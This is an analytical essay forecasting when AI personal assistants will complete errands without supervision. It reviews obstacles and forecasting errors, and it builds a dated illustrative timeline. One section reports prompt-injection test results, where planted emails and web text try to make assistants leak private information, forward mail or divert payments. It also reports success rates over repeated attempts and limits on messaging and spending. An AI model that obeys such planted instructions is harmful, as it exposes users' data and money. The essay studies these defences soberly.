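Gray Swan is a security firm that collects attacks on AI models. Its test covers coding, programmed tools and work through the screen. For results in the table based on 15 attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different sets of attacks, so the table is better evidence of each company's progress than of which one is ahead. Anthropic calls the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside test of this kind.

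The number of attempts matters because an attacker can easily send another email. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost always succeed within 200 attempts. They failed in about a fifth of scenarios, so the model must have been much easier to attack in some situations than in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

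Apart from email, assistants encounter most text from strangers in the browser, which now looks considerably safer. Anthropic had cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding safeguards around the model. Against Opus 5, attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With only 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be above 2%, and OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

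OpenAI ran the test most like a personal assistant's daily work. In each of 100 runs, dots received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks meant to make them reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacker revised an email after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

These results are impressive, but the attacker was a version of GPT-Red, the automated system whose attacks OpenAI also uses in training, so a dot may be better prepared for GPT-Red than for a criminal with a new idea. OpenAI's human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. The company changed the confirmation rules and launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged the risk acceptable because attacks were often hard to repeat and usually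 needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

When VentureBeat compared the laboratories' disclosures in spring 2026, Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. We can't tell from those disclosures whether Google's models were improving as quickly as the other laboratories' models.

A risk that one user would accept can be a serious problem for a company with millions of users. None of OpenAI's 16,600 emails succeeded, which, if we treat them as independent trials, puts the true success rate below about one in 5,500 with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a user who received 50 such emails a year would have just under a 1% chance of a successful attack in a year, but ten million such users would suffer about 90,000 successful attacks. These might also happen all at once, because the users share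 the same model and an attacker who found a working email could send it to everyone.

Companies can limit the damage from attacks even if the model doesn't resist all of them. For the dinner, the software around the model could allow messages only to guests on the original invitation, and one payment of up to $40 to the chosen restaurant. Planted text might still disrupt the dinner, but it couldn't make the assistant spend more than $40. If Ana wanted to bring a friend, though, the assistant would have to stop and ask the user. For now, letting an assistant write to and pay anyone looks hard to justify if it also reads strangers' email, even with the low rates OpenAI measured.

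### What each obstacle delays

Assistants can already get around many access problems. An agent that works through the screen doesn't need a connector, and Gemini can phone a restaurant that has no online booking. Large companies such as OpenTable, Uber, Apple and Plaid have also begun to cooperate with assistants. Shopping was the most common use of Muse a month after Amazon blocked it, so the block evidently didn't make the product useless.

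The ratings in the table below are judgements, not measurements. "Capability" means whether an assistant could do the errand if a company let it try, "release" means when a company is willing to sell the assistant for unattended use, and "coverage" means how many services and countries it works in.

| Obstacle | Delays capability | Delays release | Limits coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing connectors | Slightly | Slightly | Moderately |
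| Blocking and lawsuits | Hardly | Slightly | A great deal |
| Logins and broad permissions | Slightly | Moderately | Moderately |
| Unclear liability for payments | Hardly | Moderately | Moderately |
| Prompt injection | Slightly | A great deal | Slightly |

Blocking affects some errands far more than others. If Amazon alone blocked assistants, a forecast that they will buy "anything online" could fail, but a forecast about dinner bookings would hardly change. Restaurants mostly want the customer, and few earn money from advertisements on their booking pages. Airlines and large shops have more to lose from software that compares prices, so they are more likely to block assistants until they get a deal.

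Of these obstacles, better models have made the most measurable difference to prompt injection, but companies still have to decide how much risk to accept. They will probably let assistants run errands unattended first when the errands involve known people and small sums, and keep asking for approval before an assistant pays a stranger.

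## Why have forecasts erred in both directions?

The clearest forecasting errors were in opposite directions. The AI Digest survey underestimated the best score on OSWorld, while Toews and several makers expected useful products too soon. The same mistake about probability could have caused both errors.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most people chose the less likely bet in both of two comparisons. They preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (probability 0.48) rather than once from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (0.52). Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust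 it too little, so they overrate the chance that everything on a list will happen and underrate the chance that at least one thing will.

A dependable assistant needs five things: a good enough model, the right connectors, websites that let it in, a way to pay, and a company willing to sell it for unattended use. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being in place by some date. If the five are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a forecaster who predicts that date because each condition is likely will usually be too early. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because better models help with several conditions at once.

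It takes only one team to set a record test score. If eight teams each had an independent 20% chance of reaching some score by December, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Real teams build on the same few models, so their chances are not independent and the combined chance is lower. Still, Salesforce, Anthropic and Simular all reported leading results on OSWorld within a period of about two months in 2025, and a forecaster who considered only one of them would have been too cautious.

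The marble experiments are solid, but nobody seems to have asked people who made forecasts about assistants how they combined their probabilities. The other explanations are easier to test.

### Why some dates came too early

When OpenAI launched Operator, it published the underlying model's success rates on some sample requests. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model created a shopping list in the app Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three out of ten. It found a London concert hall for hire in eight out of ten attempts when the user gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, and in three out of ten without that help.

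A video of a successful run would look equally convincing for any of these tasks. At a 30% success rate, someone who filmed four attempts at the townhouse search would have a 76% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴). AI 2027 distinguished good demonstrations from reliability, predicting agents that were "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples)" but unreliable in practice. The AI Futures Project later graded this prediction as broadly accurate.

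A failed demonstration can mislead people too. In January 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, described ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that the technology behind such agents would never deliver what their makers had promised. Those promises included taking over large parts of people's jobs, so it is too early to know whether Marcus is right. But the failure Newport described was a poor guide to how well agents would handle menus a few months later.

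Another possible cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students who were close to finishing their undergraduate theses when they would hand them in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their best estimate. The students also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

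To find out why, the researchers had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about what might go wrong this time. In an experiment with a one-hour computer exercise, students who had just recalled how late they usually finished were still too optimistic, by a day on average. The average bias disappeared only when students also had to write a plausible story in which they finished this exercise as late as usual. Some were then too pessimistic, which offset the optimism of others, but individual predictions were no more accurate.

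*Backward planning*, a study of one possible remedy, reports that later research has found the same optimism in personal, academic and work tasks. But the fallacy concerns people's own projects. In the last of the 1994 experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish the computer exercise. The students doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5.

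If that result carries over, people who build assistants should predict dates that are too early, and people who watch them should predict dates that are too late. The builders mostly fit this pattern. The new Alexa and the new Siri both ran late, and the two Anthropic researchers who made the forecast about taxes will probably miss their date. The outsiders fit it less well. The survey's median respondent predicted too late a date for OSWorld, but Toews predicted too early a date for web agents, and AI 2027 was about a month too early on OSWorld. The planning fallacy therefore explains late products better than it explains outsiders' mistaken forecasts.

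Makers also have an incentive to predict early dates, since promising a feature can sell phones or attract investors. Newport recalls that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT began "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells agents to businesses, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

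It is hard to tell salesmanship from sincere optimism, because both produce the same early dates. One piece of evidence suggests that makers don't exaggerate everything. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that OpenAI projected in September 2024 that it would earn $11.6 billion in 2025. The company's annualised revenue went from about $6 billion to $20 billion during that year, so if it grew smoothly the total would have been about $12 billion or $13 billion. OpenAI was roughly right about its own sales, which its investors could check, but it is much harder to hold anyone to claims about what an agent will do "in the real world".

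The forecasts of mainstream use in 2025 also depended on the assumption that people would use agents for errands once agents were good at something similar. Newport thinks the industry reasoned from programming, where agents such as Claude Code had become good at long jobs, and expected the skill to carry over to other work. It carried over slowly because code is text, a program can often be tested automatically, and programmers notice many of an agent's mistakes. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel room has none of these advantages.

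Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a deeper reason. He describes a biologist who doubted that AI could do one part of her job, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell). An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and no company will build a training programme for each laboratory's version of each small task. A personal assistant faces the same difficulty with every user, since no company will train a model on which of that user's friends dislike each other.

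The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of whether more capable agents attract more users. Agents had improved greatly by the time Muse gained millions of users, but Muse was also mostly free and heavily advertised, while Operator had cost $200 a month. We can't say how much of the delay in adoption was due to ability and how much to price.

### Why some scores came sooner than expected

Epoch AI summarised the written explanations that several dozen survey respondents gave for their forecasts. Those with high forecasts for OSWorld tended to see its tasks as "engineering problems" that researchers would solve once they spent enough time on them. Those with low forecasts thought the test required skill with images as well as text, which language models lacked.

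Epoch considers the second argument overstated because agents can do much of the OSWorld test without looking at the screen. Few people knew this when they made their forecasts, so some of the pessimists misjudged the test more than the agents. Their worry still applies to a restaurant's booking page, which agents can't operate by typing commands into a terminal.

Respondents may have erred by extending past progress in a straight line. The best OSWorld score rose from 12.2% to 24.5% between April and December 2024. Extending that rise for another year gives different forecasts depending on the scale used.

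| Prediction or result for the end of 2025 | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 43% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 53% |
| Survey median | 60% |
| Simular's system, one attempt per task | 66.0% |
| Simular's system, best of ten attempts | 72.6% |

Extending the trend in percentage points would have given a forecast about ten points lower than extending it in log-odds, because scores tend to rise fastest through the middle of the range. The median respondent predicted a higher score than either method gives. Respondents expected progress to speed up but underestimated by how much. About half of their remaining error comes from Simular's use of ten attempts, and that half had more to do with predicting how people would run the test than with predicting what agents could do.

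An outdated starting score explains more of the error. When the survey closed on 20 January 2025, the best score respondents had seen was 24.5%. Three days later, OpenAI published a score of 38.1% for Operator. The median respondent had expected a rise of 35.5 points, to 60%. Adding the same rise to Operator's score gives 73.6%, which is within about a point of the actual result.

An outdated baseline also contributed to the error on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The organisers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later explained. The median forecast was a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Many respondents also expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test, but companies were more willing to do so than those respondents thought.

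Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, show how closely people follow the latest result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

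A starting score can also be too high. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, but that figure allowed five attempts per problem, and the best score on a single attempt was 62%. Some of them also argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve". That argument would have been right for OSWorld, but here it contributed to a forecast of 88%, and the result was 80.9%.

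Old information seems to have mattered a lot for the OSWorld forecasts and much less for the revenue forecasts. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the original survey's questions to users of a forecasting site, who could revise their answers during the year. By mid-June, the median answer to its OSWorld question was 72.3%, almost exactly right, though only 11 people had answered and they may have been lucky. The site's undated estimates for other questions were 73.9% for Cybench, 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified and $20.6 billion for the AI companies' combined revenue. The Cybench estimate was better than the original survey's, the SWE-bench estimate was slightly worse, and the revenue estimate was still about $10 billion too low.

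The old score is not a full explanation, though. The question compared published results at the start and end of the year, and companies always have unpublished models, so an ordinary delay in publishing would leave the year's rise about the same. The change in January was in how OpenAI had trained its agent.

The 24.5% record belonged to OSCAR, which wrapped extra software around GPT-4o and worked from screenshots with labels added to the buttons. OpenAI's new model also used GPT-4o's vision, but OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to operate screens directly, and it worked from unlabeled screenshots. The two runs probably differed in other ways, such as how many steps the agent could take, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. It still suggests that the training produced much of the 13.6-point gain, perhaps most of it.

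Forecasters had some warning, because in October 2024 Anthropic had released a model that could operate a computer and scored 22.0% from screenshots alone. The respondents who wrote about engineering problems had more or less predicted what happened next, but Patel had not fully predicted it. In June 2025, Patel judged that computer use was at about the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4, partly because there were too few recorded examples to learn from. By December, Patel was describing a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, which gave the laboratories another way to get the data. Patel's forecast about tax returns runs to 2028, so it may still prove right.

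Karpathy's account of the field's history helps explain why progress could stall for years and then speed up. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karpathy thinks researchers tried to build agents too early, when they trained neural networks to play Atari games, and needed language models first. Mowshowitz adds that abilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork exists. Someone who had watched agents fail for a decade had good reason to expect another slow year in 2025.

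There is very little evidence that old voice assistants have had a similar effect, though it is plausible that people who have spent ten years using Siri to set kitchen timers may find it hard to imagine letting one handle their email. Epoch's summary lists no reasons involving Siri or Alexa, and the respondents followed AI too closely to be judging it by those assistants. A survey of the general public might produce a different result.

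Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On OSWorld, 85.8% of 127 such ranges contained it, slightly more than expected, so most respondents had allowed for enough uncertainty. Epoch may have calculated that share from its original result of 66.3%, in which case the share for the corrected result of 72.6% is probably lower. On revenue, only 57.7% of 111 ranges contained the answer, so respondents were too confident.

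### Do models become impressive faster than they become useful?

Patel remarks in the December essay that models become impressive at the pace expected by people who think AI will soon match humans at nearly all mental work, but useful at the pace expected by those who think this will take longer.

Patel argues that companies aren't hiring AI because it can't yet do the work. Others blame slow adoption on the time that any new technology takes to spread, an explanation Patel calls "cope". Patel reasons that companies hire strangers all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who will be any good. An AI as capable as a person would be much easier to hire, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the company could copy it as often as it liked. As evidence, Patel points out that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and puts AI companies' revenue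 four orders of magnitude below that. With revenue at $30.4 billion, the gap is closer to three orders of magnitude, which is still very large.

The argument is persuasive about offices but less so about personal assistants. A human assistant can log in to Amazon with the employer's password, and Amazon is unlikely to notice. Muse can't do this while Amazon blocks it, however capable its model becomes. Some of the delay in automating errands therefore comes from blocked access rather than limited ability. But as Patel would expect, people don't seem slow to adopt an assistant, judging by the rush to try Muse.

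The record also doesn't fully support the claim about impressiveness. AI 2027, the best-known forecast from people with short timelines, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. Progress on OSWorld was also slightly slower than the scenario predicted. Models became impressive quickly, but somewhat less quickly than this group had expected.

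Revenue is a bigger problem for the claim about usefulness. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in a year, far more than the survey's respondents had expected. They don't seem to have misread the question. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind, as the survey intended, and only two clearly meant the whole year's total. The other 22 were too vague to classify. AI 2027 came closer, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By that measure, AI became useful slightly faster than people with short timelines had predicted.

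Little of that money paid for errands, though. Patel's remark is more accurate if "useful" means completing an errand without supervision, because scores for partial completion rise long before scores for strict completion do.

Neither camp has a single view of usefulness. AI 2027 forecast that AI would transform the world within a few years, but it also correctly predicted that personal assistants would struggle to win wide use in 2025. That prediction is most useful as a warning against using one milestone to date another, and it doesn't show which forecasters to trust.

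### Could the pattern be an illusion?

Forecasts may seem to have erred partly because people change what they mean between making a forecast and judging it. Patel admits to this. If shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, Patel would have been certain that it could automate half of all office work. It couldn't, and Patel argues that it is sensible to conclude that the work involves more than it seemed to. That is a good way to learn about work, but anyone who judges old forecasts by the new definition will judge too many of them to have been too early.

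How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. In mid-July 2025 the best OSWorld score was 45.2%. A straight line from 24.5% in December 2024 to the survey's forecast of 60% for the end of 2025 would have passed through about 44% that week, so the survey looked almost perfect. By the end of the year its forecast was more than 12 points too low. AI 2027 looked badly wrong in mid-July and nearly right in October.

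People also remember bold claims more easily than careful ones. Altman wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and Newport calls this a bold prediction. An Axios article reduced Weil's remarks to "2025 is the year of AI agents", which is much easier to mock than what he had said. ChatGPT did start doing things in the real world that year, though few people used it that way. Hardly anyone repeats AI 2027's dull but accurate prediction that assistants would struggle to win users. A collection of famous forecasts will therefore contain too many that predicted agents too early, and the 17 compared earlier probably do as well.

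Those 17 forecasts are too few to establish a bias. Only five have clearly turned out wrong, three too early and two too late. If early and late errors were equally likely, chance would put six errors all in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), and six is the fewest errors for which that figure falls below 5%.

A larger exercise gives some support to the idea that the direction of error depends on the kind of milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. Both groups underestimated progress on four AI milestones. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For an AI gold-medal performance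 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

The same people were much too hopeful about climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual total was about 10,000. A laboratory can win a mathematics medal by itself, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, customers and permits. A dependable assistant seems to fall somewhere between the two in how much it relies on outsiders. This comparison rests on only a handful of questions, though, and none of the AI questions involved an agent running errands.

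Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. OSWorld in 2025 was an exception, since the median respondent beat the trend on either scale.

In the table below, "strong" means that an experiment or a dated comparison suggests the cause affects forecasts like these, and "weak" means that the cause is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

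| Cause | Milestone it distorts | Direction of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging from a staged demonstration | Dependable completion, regular use | Too early; too late after a bad one | Moderate: success rates varied from 3 to 10 in 10 |
| Planning fallacy | Product releases, dependable completion | Too early, for makers | Strong for people's own tasks, moderate for products |
| Treating a chain of conditions as one | Dependable completion | Too early | Strong with marbles, untested for assistants |
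| Forgetting how many teams are trying | Demonstrations, test scores | Too late | Strong with marbles, untested for assistants |
| Makers' incentives | Product releases, regular use | Too early | Weak: hard to separate from sincere optimism |
| Assuming that use follows ability | Regular use | Too early | Moderate: web agents in 2025 |
| Extrapolating in percentage points | Test scores | Too late | Weak: respondents predicted more than the trend |
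| Starting from the wrong score | Test scores | Too late if the score is old, too early if it is inflated | Strong: FrontierMath before and after o3 |
| Missing direct training on computer use | Test scores | Too late | Moderate: Operator's jump to 38.1% |
| Judging by old voice assistants | Regular use | Too late | Weak: absent from the reasons Epoch reports |
| Shifting definitions | All four | Usually makes old forecasts look too early | Moderate: Patel's own example |
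| Remembering only bold claims | Mostly regular use | Makes forecasters look too early | Weak: a few examples |

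## How long might the remaining gap take to close?

Nobody seems to run a public forecast of when a commercial assistant will complete errands across email, calendars and outside services without supervision. Metaculus asked its users about OSWorld scores at the end of 2025 but does not appear to have opened a similar question since. Forecasts about related abilities are open, and recent results are already relevant to some of them.

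### Forecasts that are still open

The AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. The survey covered test scores, revenue and public opinion, and closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Manifold copied some of the questions, so its odds give a rough idea of what people expected early in the year.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a building or editing a video. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, so partial work earns no credit. On Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, bettors gave about even odds that the best score would pass 30% by the end of 2026.

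By July the best score was 16.1%, up from 2.5% the previous October, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In log-odds, the score rose by about 2.0 in eight months, or 3 a year, faster than OSWorld scores rose in 2025. Some of the gain came from a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50.

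Bettors on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months, slightly shorter than METR's own estimate of 129 days.

Experts have been more cautious, and progress has overtaken some of their forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For the end of 2026, they expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. If that figure has since doubled every 129 days, it passed eight hours in about November 2026.

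The same panel had made a similar mistake before, about a programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score at the end of 2030 would be 33%. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

These forecasts all concern software or freelance projects, so we can only infer what they imply for errands. METR once estimated that AI's computer use was about two years behind its software work. With that lag, the superforecasters' 2028 date would become 2030 for an eight-hour job done through the screen. Most errands are far shorter than that, and the superforecasters' dates have tended to be too late, so 2030 seems a cautious estimate of when a model will be able to do errands.

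### What the wider disagreement implies for assistants

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

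An AI that could do all white-collar work could also handle an assistant's tasks, such as rearranging a dinner. If the forecast is right, there is at least a 35–65% chance that a good enough model will exist within 13 months. Even then, Amazon might not give it access, and companies might not sell it for unattended use.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. A single estimate then changed them within three months, and a lower one could change them back. The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI Futures Project now estimates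 that actual progress is at about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. At 75% of the forecast pace, a development expected in 12 months would take 16.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. For instance, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading agents had written.

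Software can verify some parts of an errand, such as whether a booking exists, but only the diners know whether they like the restaurant. This view therefore suggests that assistants will handle routine bookings dependably before errands that depend on taste or tact. It also suggests that regular use will lag behind ability. The lag may be shorter than in a hospital or a law firm because one person can start using an assistant without reorganising anything, although the restaurants, banks and airlines that the assistant deals with do have to reorganise.

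Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait for full automation. His median date is 2040, and he puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts it above 50%.

Yet Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. An agent that can do that can presumably also use the date picker on a restaurant's booking page. His 2040 forecast is therefore a poor guide to when assistants will handle such tasks, and the two guests may disagree far less about assistants than about superintelligence.

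### An illustrative forecast

The calculation below illustrates how the inputs combine, and several of them are guesses. The milestone is a product on general sale that strictly completes 90% of errands involving an inbox or calendar and at least one outside service, needing the user only to answer questions and approve payments.

The starting point is Claude Fable 5.1's strict completion rate of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0. In log-odds, the distance to 90% is

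ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.417 / 0.583) = 2.20 − (−0.34) ≈ 2.53

The best OSWorld score rose by 2.1 in 2025. At that pace, covering 2.53 takes 1.2 years, or about 14 months.

The starting score calls for caution because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. The best strict score Steel.dev tracks without such changes is 32.0%, and the wait from there is 17 months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.0% on the simulated desktop of Michael Scott, which is closer to a personal assistant's job, and the wait from that score is ten months.

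The assumed pace is just as debatable. At twice that pace, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, the gap would close in seven months instead of 14. At half that pace, roughly the rate at which τ-bench scores rose between 2024 and 2025, it would take 29 months. Strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen by between 1.2 and a little over 2 a year, so the pace behind the 14-month estimate may be slightly optimistic.

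In tests, the agent can also access every website. Suppose that in real life 5% of errands fail because a service blocks the assistant. To complete 90% of all errands, it must complete 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%, of the rest. That doubles the required odds of success and adds four months at the middle pace. If services block 8%, the assistant must complete 97.8% of the rest, which adds nine months instead of four. If they block 10%, it must complete all of the rest to reach 90%, and if they block more than 10%, no assistant can reach 90%.

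The last step is turning a test result into a product. Recent assistants have taken up to six months to reach ordinary buyers, so the illustration uses delays of zero, three and six months. Cost is the most likely cause of delay. Simular's agent Sai had a strict completion rate of 28.25% on OSWorld 2.0 at $15.70 per task. Opus 4.8's best run in June cost $72 per task, but even at Sai's price, a $20 monthly subscription would cover only one task.

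| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per year, in log-odds | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| From 41.7% to 90% on tests | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| Share of errands that services block | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Extra time because of blocking | 1 month | 4 months | 18 months |
| Release lag | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total from December 2026 | 8 months | 21 months | 53 months |
| **90% of all errands** | **August 2027** | **September 2028** | **May 2031** |
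| From 90% to 99% on tests | 7 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| **99%, where services allow agents** | **February 2028** | **July 2029** | **February 2032** |

The dates for 99% exclude errands that websites block, because no assistant can complete 99% of all errands while websites block 5% of them. The curves compared earlier, which relate success to task length, imply that going from 90% to 99% takes 14 to 24 months, so the middle estimate of 14 months is at the short end of that range.

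The early column assumes that everything goes well at the same time, and the late column assumes that everything goes badly. Both are less likely than the middle column, though the table doesn't assign them probabilities. The milestone could also fall outside their range. For instance, a company with a good enough model might still insist on approving every email because it fears prompt injection, which would delay the milestone beyond the late column's estimate.

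### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes. The middle case takes 21 months.

| What changes | Range tried | Months to the 90% milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Double to half | 12 to 40 |
| Share of errands blocked | 2% to 8% | 19 to 27 |
| Starting score | 62.0% to 32.0% | 17 to 24 |
| Release lag | None to 6 months | 18 to 24 |

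As long as services block only a small share of errands, the forecast depends far more on how fast agents improve than on anything else. Two people who agree about today's agents can still differ by more than two years if one expects AI research to speed up and the other expects the remaining errors to be hard to fix. Changing the assumed starting score from 32% to 42% moves the forecast by less than three months.

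Blocking behaves differently because it can prevent the milestone from ever being reached. It makes little difference up to about 5%, then adds more and more time, and beyond 10% the forecast changes from 2028 to never. The milestone's wording matters here too. If it covers only restaurants and hotels, blocking would probably stay well below 10%, but if it includes buying things on Amazon, blocking might already be above that level.

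### Why it could come sooner

AI-assisted research is the strongest reason to expect an earlier date. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress is already faster than it was in 2025, and Lifland and colleagues expect it to accelerate further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and adds that these are becoming harder to measure. Faster research may not make assistants more dependable at errands at the same rate, since a laboratory may spend the extra effort on programming and mathematics.

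Forecasts about software have also become outdated quickly this year. In January, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By the time Cotra wrote a follow-up about underestimating AI again, METR's estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours.

Direct training could particularly improve how models handle errands. *Claw-Anything* reports that training a small open model on simulated personal tasks raised its pass rate by 1.5 in log-odds, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the middle pace. Even without training, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.6, or more than three months of progress, when it was made to decide what to ask its user before starting. The largest models won't necessarily gain as much, but companies have had little time to train them on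 this kind of work.

The starting score is also out of date, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which has a higher partial score on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0. If strict completion rose by the same amount in log-odds, the gap is already about three months shorter. Scores on office work are even higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on multi-hour jobs for bankers, lawyers and consultants that use Google's office tools. At the middle pace, rising from there to 90% would take six months, although those jobs don't involve making arrangements with outside businesses, such as booking a restaurant.

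### Why it could take longer

Real inboxes may be harder than simulated ones, but nobody has measured the effect of ten years of real clutter. The nearest measurement is from Li and colleagues, who found that partial scores dropped by about 1.0 in log-odds with vaguer requests. A drop of that size equals six months of progress at the middle pace and would move the middle date from September 2028 to March 2029. However, agents have done at least as well in the invented lives of Michael Scott and Jordan Avery as on OSWorld 2.0, so personal data alone doesn't seem to make a task harder.

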